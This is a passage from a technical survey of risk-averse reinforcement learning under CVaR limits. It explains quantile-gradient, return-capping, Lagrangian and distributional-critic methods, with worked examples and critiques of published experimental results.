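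where $\pi^n$ is a risk-neutral policy, $\pi'$ an adjustable one, and $w(s)$ the probability of using the adjustable one in state $s$. The algorithm stores every episode and trains $\pi^n$ on all of them with implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data. The CVaR gradient trains only $\pi'$ and $w$. Because $\pi^n$ already reaches the goal fairly often, fewer episodes end in the same bad outcome and the tail is less likely to be flat.

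In a version of the maze, $w$ became high only near the start, where the safe route branches off. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, Luo and colleagues added a random reward with mean zero for landing on the right. At $\alpha = 0.1$ with 30 episodes per update, only three of which fall in the tail, the mixture earned about as much reward as the risk-neutral method and landed on the left more often.

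It also moved away from the noisy region in two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, where the plain CVaR gradient left the robot near its starting point. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because a policy could earn high returns in both tasks while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what counted as cautious. Luo and Delage (2026) later dropped both tasks for this reason in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

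The mixture can fail when avoiding risk requires the opposite of what the risk-neutral policy does. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) added 70 points to the noisy reward on the right side of Lunar Lander, which made that side better on average. The mixture then converged to the risk-neutral policy.

### Capping the good episodes

Mead and colleagues keep every episode in the update but cap how well it can score. In terms of cost, they replace $C$ with $\max(C, \eta)$, so every cost below the threshold $\eta$ counts as $\eta$. With $\eta = 20$, the ten costs become eight 20s, a 60 and a 90, with a mean of 31. The eight good episodes are each 11 below this mean, so the update makes their actions more likely.

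Since $\max(C,\eta) = \eta + (C-\eta)_+$, minimising the average of $\max(C,\eta)$ is the inner problem of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Mead and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that minimises this capped average also has the best CVaR. At the same threshold, capping has the same expected gradient as the CVaR method, apart from a factor of $\alpha$. The practical gains must therefore come from how the algorithm assigns credit and chooses the threshold.

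For credit assignment, the algorithm splits the capped cost into steps. With $C_t$ the cost accumulated through step $t$, the adjusted cost is

$$c'_t = \max(C_t, \eta) - \max(C_{t-1}, \eta).$$

If $\eta = 20$ and the running cost rises from 0 to 5, then 15, then 60, the adjusted step costs are 0, 0 and 40. A standard algorithm can learn directly from these adjusted costs and attribute the excess over $\eta$ to the third step.

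Blindness to success depends on the threshold. The plain method uses the current policy's VaR, which is 100 for the robot at $p = 0.2$. The best policy never takes the shortcut, so its VaR is 0, and using that as the threshold makes the gradient of the capped average 16 instead of zero. The best policy's VaR is unknown in practice, so the algorithm moves the threshold part of the way towards each new batch's VaR but keeps it at or below a ceiling. The CVaR of any known policy, such as one that does nothing, is a valid ceiling because the best policy's VaR cannot exceed it.

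A constraint provides a natural ceiling on the threshold, since any policy that meets the constraint has a VaR of at most $d$. With the budget and threshold both at 25, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for the robot has a gradient of 120. The expression overstates CVaR, at 175 instead of 100, but its gradient pushes $p$ in the right direction. As $p$ falls, the best threshold falls to 0 and the overstatement can disappear.

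Mead and colleagues tested capping with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that discourages large updates. In a Guarded Maze at $\alpha = 0.05$, agents trained with capping found the cautious route in all six runs. Agents trained with PPO on only the worst 5% of episodes found it in two runs, and those trained with the plain CVaR gradient never reached the goal. In the betting game from Bäuerle and Ott, agents trained with the plain gradient learned to bet nothing, although betting carefully gives a better CVaR.

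Results depended heavily on the ceiling. In the mazes, the theoretically correct ceiling did worse than looser ones. The long route is more than twice as long as the short one in the version with separate cells, and a tight ceiling penalised the extra steps before the agent had learned the long route's benefit. In Lunar Lander, the ceiling from a do-nothing policy was unreliable, so Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 extra steps to obtain.

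### Adding quantile gradients

CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to $\alpha$. Luo and Delage therefore optimise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta\big],$$

which equals CVaR for every $\omega$ between 0 and 1. The point of writing it twice is that the two terms allow different estimators. As Hau and colleagues showed, VaR can be broken down step by step, so an algorithm can learn its part from every transition in every episode.

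The method trains a distributional critic, a network that predicts the quantiles of future return, here converted to cost. For each episode, it draws a level $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$ and looks up the predicted cost at that level. Suppose the prediction is 60 and the first step costs 10. The method then finds the level at which the critic predicts a remaining cost of 50 from the next state, and uses that level for the next step. At each step, it compares the observed cost and the new prediction with the old prediction, and makes actions that did better than predicted more likely. It adds the gradient from this update to the usual CVaR gradient with weight $\omega$.

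Luo and Delage compared their method with the plain gradient, capping and mixtures, using ten runs per task. Each update used only 20 episodes, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ two episodes were in the tail. In the maze, their method quickly learned the cautious route, which capping found in only some runs. In Lunar Lander at $\alpha = 0.2$, theirs was the only method to land on the left almost every time, and it had the best CVaR.

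The comparison with capping is less decisive than these results suggest. Luo and Delage left out PPO's reuse of earlier samples to compare the methods on equal terms. In the maze, they also appear to have set the capping threshold to its theoretically correct value, which had worked badly for Mead and colleagues in similar mazes. All their tests used $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2, well above the 0.01 at which Greenberg's sampler worked.

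It is also unknown whether the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage note that one can reduce $\omega$ to zero during training, after which only the CVaR gradient remains and its convergence guarantees apply. The quantile term then helps the policy through the early stage, when the tail alone gives too little information.

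## Enforcing the limit with an adjustable penalty

The CVaR gradient gives the direction that reduces tail cost, but it does not determine how much return to give up for the reduction. The Lagrangian method sets this trade-off by penalizing tail cost with a weight $\lambda \geq 0$, the Lagrange multiplier. During training, $\lambda$ rises while the measured tail cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

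### The saddle-point problem

For a limit of $d$ on CVaR, the method works with the function

$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big] - d\Big)$$

and looks for a solution of $\max_{\lambda\geq 0}\min_{\theta,\eta} L$. The bracket is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for CVaR minus the budget. At a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem has no constraint, and the agent simply pays $\lambda$ for each unit of CVaR. If the result is over budget, a higher $\lambda$ increases $L$. If it is under budget, a lower $\lambda$ does. At the solution, either CVaR equals $d$ or $\lambda$ is zero. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle point, because no change of policy or threshold lowers $L$ and no change of $\lambda$ raises it.

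### One round of training

The basic algorithm of Chow and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy.
2. Move the threshold: $\eta \leftarrow \eta - \zeta_\eta\,\lambda\,\big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\text{share of episodes with } C \geq \eta\big)$.
3. Move the policy parameters $\theta$ by a step of size $\zeta_\theta$ that lowers $L$, using the ordinary gradient for return and $\lambda$ times the CVaR gradient for cost.
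4. Move the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \zeta_\lambda\big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i (C_i-\eta)_+ - d\big)$, and set it to 0 if the result is negative.

The ten episodes from the previous section have a CVaR of 75 at $\alpha = 0.2$. With a budget of 25, a current multiplier of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow 0.5 + 0.01\,(75 - 25) = 1.0 .$$

The policy update penalizes each episode by $\lambda/\alpha$ for every unit of cost above the threshold. With a threshold of 20, the penalty for the episode with a cost of 90 therefore doubles from 175 to 350. If the next batch has a CVaR of 20, the multiplier falls by only 0.05.

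This calculation assumes that the threshold has reached VaR. At a threshold of 15, the expression is 77.5 instead of 75, so $\lambda$ rises slightly too far until step 2 has raised the threshold. Step 2 multiplies the threshold's update by $\lambda$, so the threshold cannot move while $\lambda$ is zero. If it is stuck at 60, the expression is at least 60 even for a policy that never incurs a cost, and $\lambda$ has to rise before the threshold can fall. Taking the threshold from the sorted costs of each batch avoids this.

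The threshold has the largest step size, so that it stays close to the VaR of the current policy. The multiplier has the smallest, so that the policy can adapt to one penalty before the penalty changes much.

Chow and colleagues also give actor-critic versions, which use a critic to update the policy after every step of an episode. In these versions, unlike in the basic algorithm, the policy observes how much of the threshold is left. A version for chance constraints needs no threshold and raises $\lambda$ when the share of episodes over budget exceeds the permitted share.

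### What the convergence theorem covers

Chow and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm converges, with probability 1, to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. The theorem has these conditions:

- States and actions are finite in number, costs are bounded, and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.
- The probability of each action changes smoothly with the policy parameters.
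- At least one policy has a CVaR strictly below the budget.
- Each step size shrinks slowly enough that its sum over all updates is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's step goes to zero, as does the ratio of the policy's step to the threshold's.

For example, the step sizes at update $k$ could be $k^{-0.6}$ for the threshold, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier. Even after a million updates, the policy's step size is only about 16 times smaller than the threshold's, and the multiplier's is only about 16 times smaller than the policy's, so the separation the proof relies on takes a long time to appear. The theorem does not cover training with constant step sizes.

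The proof treats the slower quantities as fixed while the faster ones converge. The threshold converges to VaR, and the policy then converges to a local minimum of $L$ for the current multiplier $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ also converges to a value below its upper bound, CVaR must be within its limit, because otherwise $\lambda$ would still be rising.

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many updates and does not bound violations during training. A multiplier that starts at zero rises only when the measured CVaR exceeds the budget. To reach $\lambda = 2$ with a constant step of 0.01, the gaps between measured CVaR and budget have to add up to 200, for example over four batches with a CVaR of 75 against a budget of 25. A smaller step makes training smoother but requires more violation before the multiplier is large enough. The theorem also gives no number of updates after which the policy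 is safe, and a local optimum may have a much lower return than the best safe policy.

### Two experiments by Chow and colleagues

In the first experiment, a buyer chooses at each of up to 20 steps whether to accept the current price or wait. The price starts at 1, and at each step it either doubles, with probability 0.65, or halves. Waiting costs 0.1 per step. Total discounted cost has a limit of 3, imposed either on its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ or through a chance constraint at the same level. The policy-gradient methods used 500,000 training episodes per update, and each final policy ran for 10,000 test episodes.

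| Method | Mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.99 | 2.06 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.82 | 4.01 |

Both CVaR methods met the limit. The actor-critic policy with the chance constraint also met its own limit, with a VaR of 2.3, but its worst 5% of episodes averaged 4.01. The CVaR methods left much of the budget unused, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optima. They suggest combining the cautious policy with the unconstrained one to use the rest. If the agent picks one of the two at random before each episode, most of the highest-cost episodes come from the unconstrained policy, so the designer has to find the right share of each by measurement.

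The setup raises doubts about these figures. As printed, a purchase costs at least 5, which would put every policy's total cost above 3 even after discounting. If 5 is instead the maximum price, buying at once costs exactly 1 with no risk, which beats every policy in the table on both measures. Either the paper misstates the problem or all the methods failed to find an easy solution.

The second experiment used an advertising simulator that Adobe had trained on real visits to a large company's website. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps and received a reward of 1 for each click. The stated limit required the worst 5% of users to average at least 0.12 discounted clicks. With the limit, the policy-gradient method's reported CVaR rose from 0.037 to 0.126, while mean clicks fell from 0.396 to 0.287. For the actor-critic method, CVaR rose from 0 to 0.137 and the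 mean fell from 0.581 to 0.253.

The reported values cannot be averages over the worst 5% of users. If the mean is 0.287 clicks, at least 60% of users never click, so the worst 5% average zero. The values would fit an average over the worst 95%, which suggests a mix-up between 0.05 and 0.95. In that case, the limit made the policy depend less on a few frequent clickers but did not protect the users with the worst results.

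### Oscillation and PID control

The multiplier update sums past gaps between CVaR and the budget, so $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as CVaR is over budget, even if CVaR is falling quickly. The multiplier therefore peaks just as CVaR reaches the budget. The policy then becomes too cautious, $\lambda$ drifts down, and cost rises again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a control problem. Engineers call a rule that only adds up past errors integral control, and they usually stabilise it by adding a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its rate of change. With $e$ the current gap between cost and budget, and $\Delta$ the change in cost since the last update, the multiplier becomes

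$$\lambda = \Big(K_P\,e + K_I \sum e + K_D\,(\Delta)_+\Big)_+ .$$

The designer chooses the three constants. In this example, $K_I = 0.01$, the proportional constant is either 0 or 0.01, and there is no derivative term:

| CVaR minus budget | $\lambda$, integral only | $\lambda$, with proportional term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| −10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

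With the proportional term, the penalty weight $\lambda$ reacts sooner and starts to fall before CVaR drops to the budget. Stooke and colleagues found less oscillation and fewer violations on simulated robot tasks, but their limits were on average cost. The method is harder to use with a tail limit because CVaR estimates from small batches are noisy. The proportional and derivative terms pass that noise directly into $\lambda$, while the integral term averages it out. Smoothing the CVaR estimate first helps, but $\lambda$ then reacts more slowly.

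### CPPO and a moving limit

Later work combined the Lagrangian method with PPO. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) wanted policies that still work when the environment changes or the sensor readings are wrong. They prove that the possible loss of return from either disturbance grows with the gap between the expected returns from the best and worst states. That gap depends on extreme states and is hard to estimate, so their algorithm, CPPO, limits the tail of return instead, requiring the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes to average at least a given return.

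CPPO uses the same kind of threshold and multiplier as the algorithm above, but limits low return instead of high cost. Ying and colleagues report that CPPO achieved higher return than the baselines in simulated robot control tasks and was more robust to both kinds of disturbance. These results don't show whether CPPO can stay within a safety budget, because the tasks had no separate cost limit and CPPO resets the required return after each batch, based on the latest returns. The requirement can therefore drop if the policy gets worse.

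Ying and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average return of the best constrained policy. If the best unconstrained policy averages $J$ and no episode can return more than $M$, the bound is $(J-(1-\alpha)M)/\alpha$. For $J = 80$, $M = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is $-100$, so the bound is weak when the tail fraction $\alpha$ is small.

### When no price gives the right policy

The designer wants the best policy that meets the limit, but the saddle-point method finds the best policy for a given penalty weight $\lambda$, which may be a different one. Suppose the robot's shortcut earns 100 points and incurs a cost of 100, with a budget of 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The best permitted policy takes the shortcut with probability $p = 0.025$. With penalty weight $\lambda$, always taking the shortcut scores $100 - 100\lambda$ and never taking it scores 0. The robot does best by always taking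 it when $\lambda$ is below 1 and never taking it when $\lambda$ is above 1, so no value of $\lambda$ makes $p = 0.025$ the best choice.

This happens because the threshold moves with the policy. If the robot always takes the shortcut, the threshold rises to 100 and no cost exceeds it. With the threshold fixed at 0, the limit becomes $1{,}000p \leq 25$, which is an ordinary limit on average cost. At $\lambda = 0.1$, every $p$ then gets the same score, including the correct one.

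*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* builds on this property, using the tail of values at individual steps instead of episode totals. For a fixed threshold, the problem is a CMDP with altered rewards. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that a CMDP has the same optimal value whether maximisation or minimisation comes first, provided some policy is strictly within the limit. The method therefore searches over thresholds in an outer loop and adjusts the multiplier in an inner loop.

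The result holds only if some policy is strictly within the limit at every threshold in a range around the best one. With neural-network policies, a gap of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ remains, where $\epsilon$ measures the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap is of order $100\epsilon$.

The resulting algorithm is a wrapper around a standard method such as PPO. At each step, PPO receives the reward

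$$r_t - \lambda\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}(v_t-\eta)_+ - d\Big),$$

where $v_t$ is the quantity to limit, such as speed, and $d$ is now a limit per step. After PPO has updated the policy, the wrapper runs new episodes and adjusts $\lambda$ and $\eta$. A convergence theorem covers this procedure if PPO always returns a nearly optimal policy for the current price and threshold, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. The number of iterations in the theorem can grow as the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the error may take 256 times as many.

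The experiments used Safety-Gymnasium with $\alpha = 0.3$ and small random disturbances to the robot's actions. In the navigation tasks, the comparison was with PPO without any limit:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, wrapper | Reward, PPO | Reward, wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
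| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The results are averages over ten episodes, all from the same starting state. A failure that happens one time in twenty could easily not appear in ten episodes. The cost limit in these tasks was zero. Since cost is never negative, a CVaR of zero and a mean of zero both require that no cost ever occurs, so the tasks do not test control of the tail. The condition for the duality result also fails, because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero.

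The speed tasks are a better test because their limits are above zero. Across four simulated robots, the multiplier and threshold settled into narrow ranges, and the threshold matched the speed quantile it was supposed to track. This took up to 18 million training steps, after a search over step sizes from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$.

### Reading the training log

Most failures are visible in plots of $\lambda$, CVaR and return. Oscillation appears as regular swings in which $\lambda$ peaks as CVaR crosses the budget. Using a smaller step size for the multiplier or adding a proportional term to its update usually helps.

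If $\lambda$ keeps rising while CVaR stays flat above the budget, the limit may be infeasible, as in the earlier example where an unavoidable accident keeps CVaR at 100 or more. With a budget of 25 and a step of 0.01, $\lambda$ then rises by at least 0.75 per update indefinitely. But the robot that takes the shortcut with $p = 0.2$ shows the same pattern, because its CVaR gradient is zero. Training on mean cost alone distinguishes the two cases, because it teaches the robot to avoid the shortcut but cannot remove the accident.

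A cap on $\lambda$ can hide this failure, because the multiplier levels off at the cap and appears to have converged while the policy still exceeds the limit. Chow and colleagues call this a spurious fixed point and double the cap whenever it happens, but the doubling never ends if no policy can meet the limit.

A low return and a CVaR far below the budget usually mean that the agent has stopped doing the task. The multiplier update makes this likely because $\lambda$ can rise much faster than it falls. With a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.01, one batch with a CVaR of 1,000 raises $\lambda$ by 9.75. Since CVaR cannot be negative, $\lambda$ can fall by at most 0.25 per update, so undoing that increase takes at least 39 updates. Meanwhile, the penalty can outweigh the reward, and standing still may be the best policy. With a budget of zero, $\lambda$ can never fall, which may be why the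 wrapper lost 89% of the reward in the Button task. Limiting how much one batch can raise $\lambda$ reduces the risk that the agent stops doing the task, but $\lambda$ then also responds more slowly to a real increase in danger.

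## Learning the distribution of future cost

The algorithms described so far mostly take one number from each episode, its total cost. A critic can learn from every step. An ordinary cost critic is a network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the mean cost still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. It learns by comparing that prediction with the cost of one step plus its own prediction for the next state. CVaR does not add up from step to step in this way, but the whole distribution does. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random future cost, then

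$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. Suppose a step costs 5 and leads to a state where the remaining cost is 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise. Without discounting, the cost from the current step onwards is 5 or 105, with the same probabilities, and its $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 105.

A distributional critic learns $Z$ instead of its mean, so an algorithm can estimate the tail at every step and for every available action. The critic can also learn from old data, including the same rare accident many times, whereas the policy-gradient methods discard each batch after using it.

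### A Gaussian critic

The best-known algorithm of this kind is worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). Yang, Simão, Tindemans and Spaan introduced it in 2021 and revised it in 2023. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) describes both versions. WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps in a replay buffer and gives the policy a bonus for random actions so that it keeps exploring.

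The 2021 version assumes that future cost has a Gaussian distribution, so the critic needs only a mean $Q$ and a variance $V$. One network predicts each. The mean follows the usual update. The update for the variance, which Yang takes from Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, is equivalent to

$$V(s,a) = \gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s',a')] + \mathrm{Var}[Q(s',a')]\big)$$

when the step's cost depends only on the state and action. The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the next step, and the second is the difference between the places where that step might lead. CVaR then has a closed form:

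$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in front of $\sqrt{V}$ is 0 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.755 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

The policy update maximises predicted reward plus the exploration bonus, minus $\lambda$ times this CVaR. The multiplier update also uses the critic's CVaR, averaged over stored steps. Yang usually gives the multiplier a larger learning rate than the networks. Chow and colleagues' convergence theorem requires the opposite order, and Yang offers no convergence proof.

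In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal near a single hazard. Each step inside the hazard had a cost of 1, and the budget was 15. Yang trained each method three times and ran 300 test episodes. SAC-Lag is the same algorithm with a limit on mean cost.

| Method | Mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
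| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag met its limit, but the worst tenth of episodes accounted for 14.2 of its mean cost of 14.3. WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.1$ brought the cost of that tail just within the limit, but had the lowest return in the table.

Any policy that meets the limit for $\alpha = 0.9$ also meets the limit on the mean, so the best SAC-Lag policy should earn at least as much as WCSAC does in that row. The policy SAC-Lag found earned half as much. SAC-Lag had evidently not found its best policy, and part of WCSAC's advantage here may come from luck in training.

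### How wrong is the Gaussian?

The robot that takes a shortcut costing 100 with probability $p$, and otherwise incurs no cost, gives a simple check at $\alpha = 0.1$:

| $p$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 2.5 | 15.6 | 29.9 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 62.7 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 137.8 | 100 |

The formula understates the CVaR of the 90/10 policy by more than a third, but at $p = 0.5$ it gives a CVaR higher than any possible cost.

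Tangri and Calliess tested the assumption on policies trained with their own algorithm, Canary, under a limit of 2% on the share of episodes over budget. They calculated how many standard deviations the budget lay above the mean episodic cost. The median was 6.1 on EcoAnt, where a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, and 5.0 on PointGoal, where a robot navigates around hazards. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by that much with a probability of the order of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, respectively. The policies exceeded the budget in 0.2% and 1.1% of episodes, about two million and 30,000 times as often. Cantelli's inequality allows up to 2.6% and 3.8% at those distances.

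These figures are a reason never to use a Gaussian to certify that a disaster is rare. They are weaker evidence about WCSAC, which Tangri and Calliess did not run. WCSAC uses the Gaussian to estimate CVaR rather than a probability far out in the tail, and the possible error in CVaR is much smaller. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the Gaussian formula adds 2.4 standard deviations to the mean, while the worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would require adding 7. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the numbers are 1.755 and 3.

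### Learning the quantiles

The 2023 version of WCSAC drops the assumption. Its critic is an implicit quantile network, which takes a level $u$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and predicts the cost $Z_u(s,a)$ at that position in the sorted order. To train it, the algorithm draws two random levels, $u$ and $u'$, and calculates the error

$$x = c + \gamma Z_{u'}(s',a') - Z_u(s,a).$$

The loss is roughly $u\,|x|$ if the prediction was too low and $(1-u)\,|x|$ if it was too high. At $u = 0.9$, the loss for a prediction of 50 is 9 when the target is 60 and 1 when the target is 40. Raising the prediction by one unit reduces the loss by 0.9 for each target above it and increases the loss by 0.1 for each target below it. These changes cancel when one target in ten is above the prediction, which is the definition of the 90% quantile.

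To estimate CVaR, the algorithm averages predictions at random levels between $1-\alpha$ and 1. This range, from Yang's text, is the correct one to implement. The printed algorithm draws levels between $\alpha$ and 1, which is the same range at $\alpha = 0.5$ but at $\alpha = 0.1$ averages the worst 90% of costs instead of the worst 10%.

To make training smoother, the actual loss replaces $|x|$ with a Huber function, which is quadratic for errors smaller than a constant $\kappa$. Yang warns that this can bias the learned distribution, and the bias is large when costs are small. Suppose the cost is 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise, with $\kappa = 1$ as in Yang's experiments. Every error falls in the quadratic range, so the value that minimises the loss is no longer a quantile. The predictions for the top tenth of quantile levels average 0.70, although the true CVaR is 1. Scaling up the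 costs or reducing $\kappa$ makes the error smaller.

Yang first compared the two critics on a toy problem in which a spy carries out up to 100 missions, choosing how much risk to take on each. When every spy completed all the missions, total cost was close to Gaussian and both critics kept CVaR within the limit at $\alpha = 0.1$. In a second variant, spies who had learned too little after five missions had to retire, which split the costs into two clusters. The Gaussian critic then met the limit only for $\alpha$ of about 0.7 or more, while the quantile critic met it at every $\alpha$ tested.

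On Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, Yang trained each method ten times and tested it on 1,000 episodes. The harder tasks were PointGoal and CarButton. In CarButton, a car has to press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. The cost budget was 25.

| Critic | PointGoal: mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5}$ | Return | CarButton: mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5}$ | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
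| Gaussian, $\alpha = 1$ | 40.4 | 61.2 | 23.1 | 65.0 | 80.9 | 11.5 |
| Gaussian, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 37.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 1$ | 23.4 | 28.7 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| Quantile, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 20.8 | 22.6 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |

Only the quantile critic met its limits, but the shape of the tail cannot fully explain why. At $\alpha = 1$ the Gaussian formula reduces to the mean, so it assumes nothing about the tail, and the policies still had mean costs of 40 and 65. The quantile critic seems to have improved the estimate of the mean as well. It roughly doubled the time for each gradient step. In CarButton, the safe policies did almost none of the task.

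The tail in these tests is the worst half of episodes. With a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5}$ of 22.6, the worst tenth could still average as much as 113. Smaller tails are also harder for a critic to learn, because it trains on few examples of them. If an update draws 32 levels at random, about three lie in the worst tenth and usually none in the worst hundredth.

Tangri and Calliess tested a distributional cost critic under their 2% limit as part of CVaR-CPO, an algorithm that also restricts the size of each policy update. In the second half of training, CVaR-CPO exceeded the budget in 3.8% of episodes on EcoAnt, 1.5% on PointGoal and 2.0% on the IcyLake grid. The share of training runs that stayed within the 2% limit was 0%, 87% and 53%, respectively. Quantile critics have nevertheless become common, for example in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025)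 and in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which discards the lowest predicted cost quantiles to keep the estimate conservative.

### Why the critic's CVaR is not the episode's CVaR

A critic estimates the CVaR of future cost from a given state, so even a perfect critic does not estimate the CVaR of cost over all episodes. Suppose one episode in ten starts in a narrow corridor and costs 100, and the others cost nothing. A perfect critic gives a CVaR of 100 in the corridor and 0 from the other starting states, which averages 10 over the starting states. The $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ over episodes is 100. With a budget of 25, a multiplier that follows the critic's average would fall even though the CVaR over episodes exceeds the budget.

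Averaging CVaR over starting states can understate the tail of cost but never overstate it. The CVaR over all episodes uses the worst tenth overall, which may come entirely from the corridor, whereas the average uses the worst tenth from each kind of start.

WCSAC averages over all stored steps, not just the first ones. Yang argues that this is valid when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because every visited state then resembles a starting state. In a short episode, states near the end have little future cost, which lowers the average.

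The estimate is also discounted, so Yang converts the budget by assuming that cost is spread evenly over the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. Yang acknowledges that real costs are uneven and often absent early on. The same accident can therefore exceed the budget or fall well within it, depending on how many steps before the accident the critic estimates the cost.

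Finally, the critic estimates only future cost, so a robot that has used 20 of its 25 units gets the same estimate as one that has used none. State augmentation, which WCSAC does not use, fixes this by also giving the critic the cost so far, $y$. If costs are not discounted, the average of $(y + Z_u - \eta)_+$ over all levels $u$ then estimates the expected excess over a threshold $\eta$, which is the quantity in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With $y = 20$, $\eta = 25$ and a remaining cost of 5 or 25 with equal probability, the expected excess is $(0 + 20)/2 = 10$. Averaging these estimates over starting states does give the correct overall expected excess, because they are ordinary expectations that share one threshold.

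### Early errors and Safe Langevin SAC

WCSAC uses its critic both to choose the direction of the policy update and to set the multiplier, so an estimate of cost that is too low weakens both safeguards. This is most likely early in training, when the buffer contains few accidents and the critic's targets come from its own untrained predictions. One-step updates also carry information about a cost backwards slowly. If the estimates are stored in a simple table, an accident 100 steps ahead can take 100 sweeps through the states to affect the estimate at the start. While the estimate stays too low, the multiplier falls and the policy learns to collect reward in dangerous places.

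The problem does not always correct itself. In PointGoal and CarButton, the Gaussian version's multiplier quickly settled at a small value while real costs stayed far above the budget. Yang concludes that the algorithm was treating an unsafe policy as safe and so stopped improving it.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that if the predicted quantiles have a root mean square error of $\delta$, the error in CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$ this bound is 3.2, which exceeds the discounted budget of 2.5 in the example above. A designer could subtract this margin from the budget, but calculating $\delta$ requires knowing the true distribution. The paper leaves the margin out because the critic's training loss fell to a low level. This is weak evidence that $\delta$ is small, since the targets come partly from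 the critic itself and predictions that are consistent but wrong can also have a low loss.

Their algorithm, Safe Langevin SAC, updates the multiplier $\lambda$ as in the basic Lagrangian method, using the CVaR of actual, undiscounted costs in a window of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimates. This avoids both converting the budget and averaging over states. The quantile critic still supplies the direction of the policy update. For reward, the algorithm trains three pairs of critics with random noise added to each parameter update, which is the "Langevin" part. The noise keeps these critics different from one another and is meant to prevent them from settling on poor solutions. The same noise made the cost critic's tail estimates unstable, so that critic trains without it.

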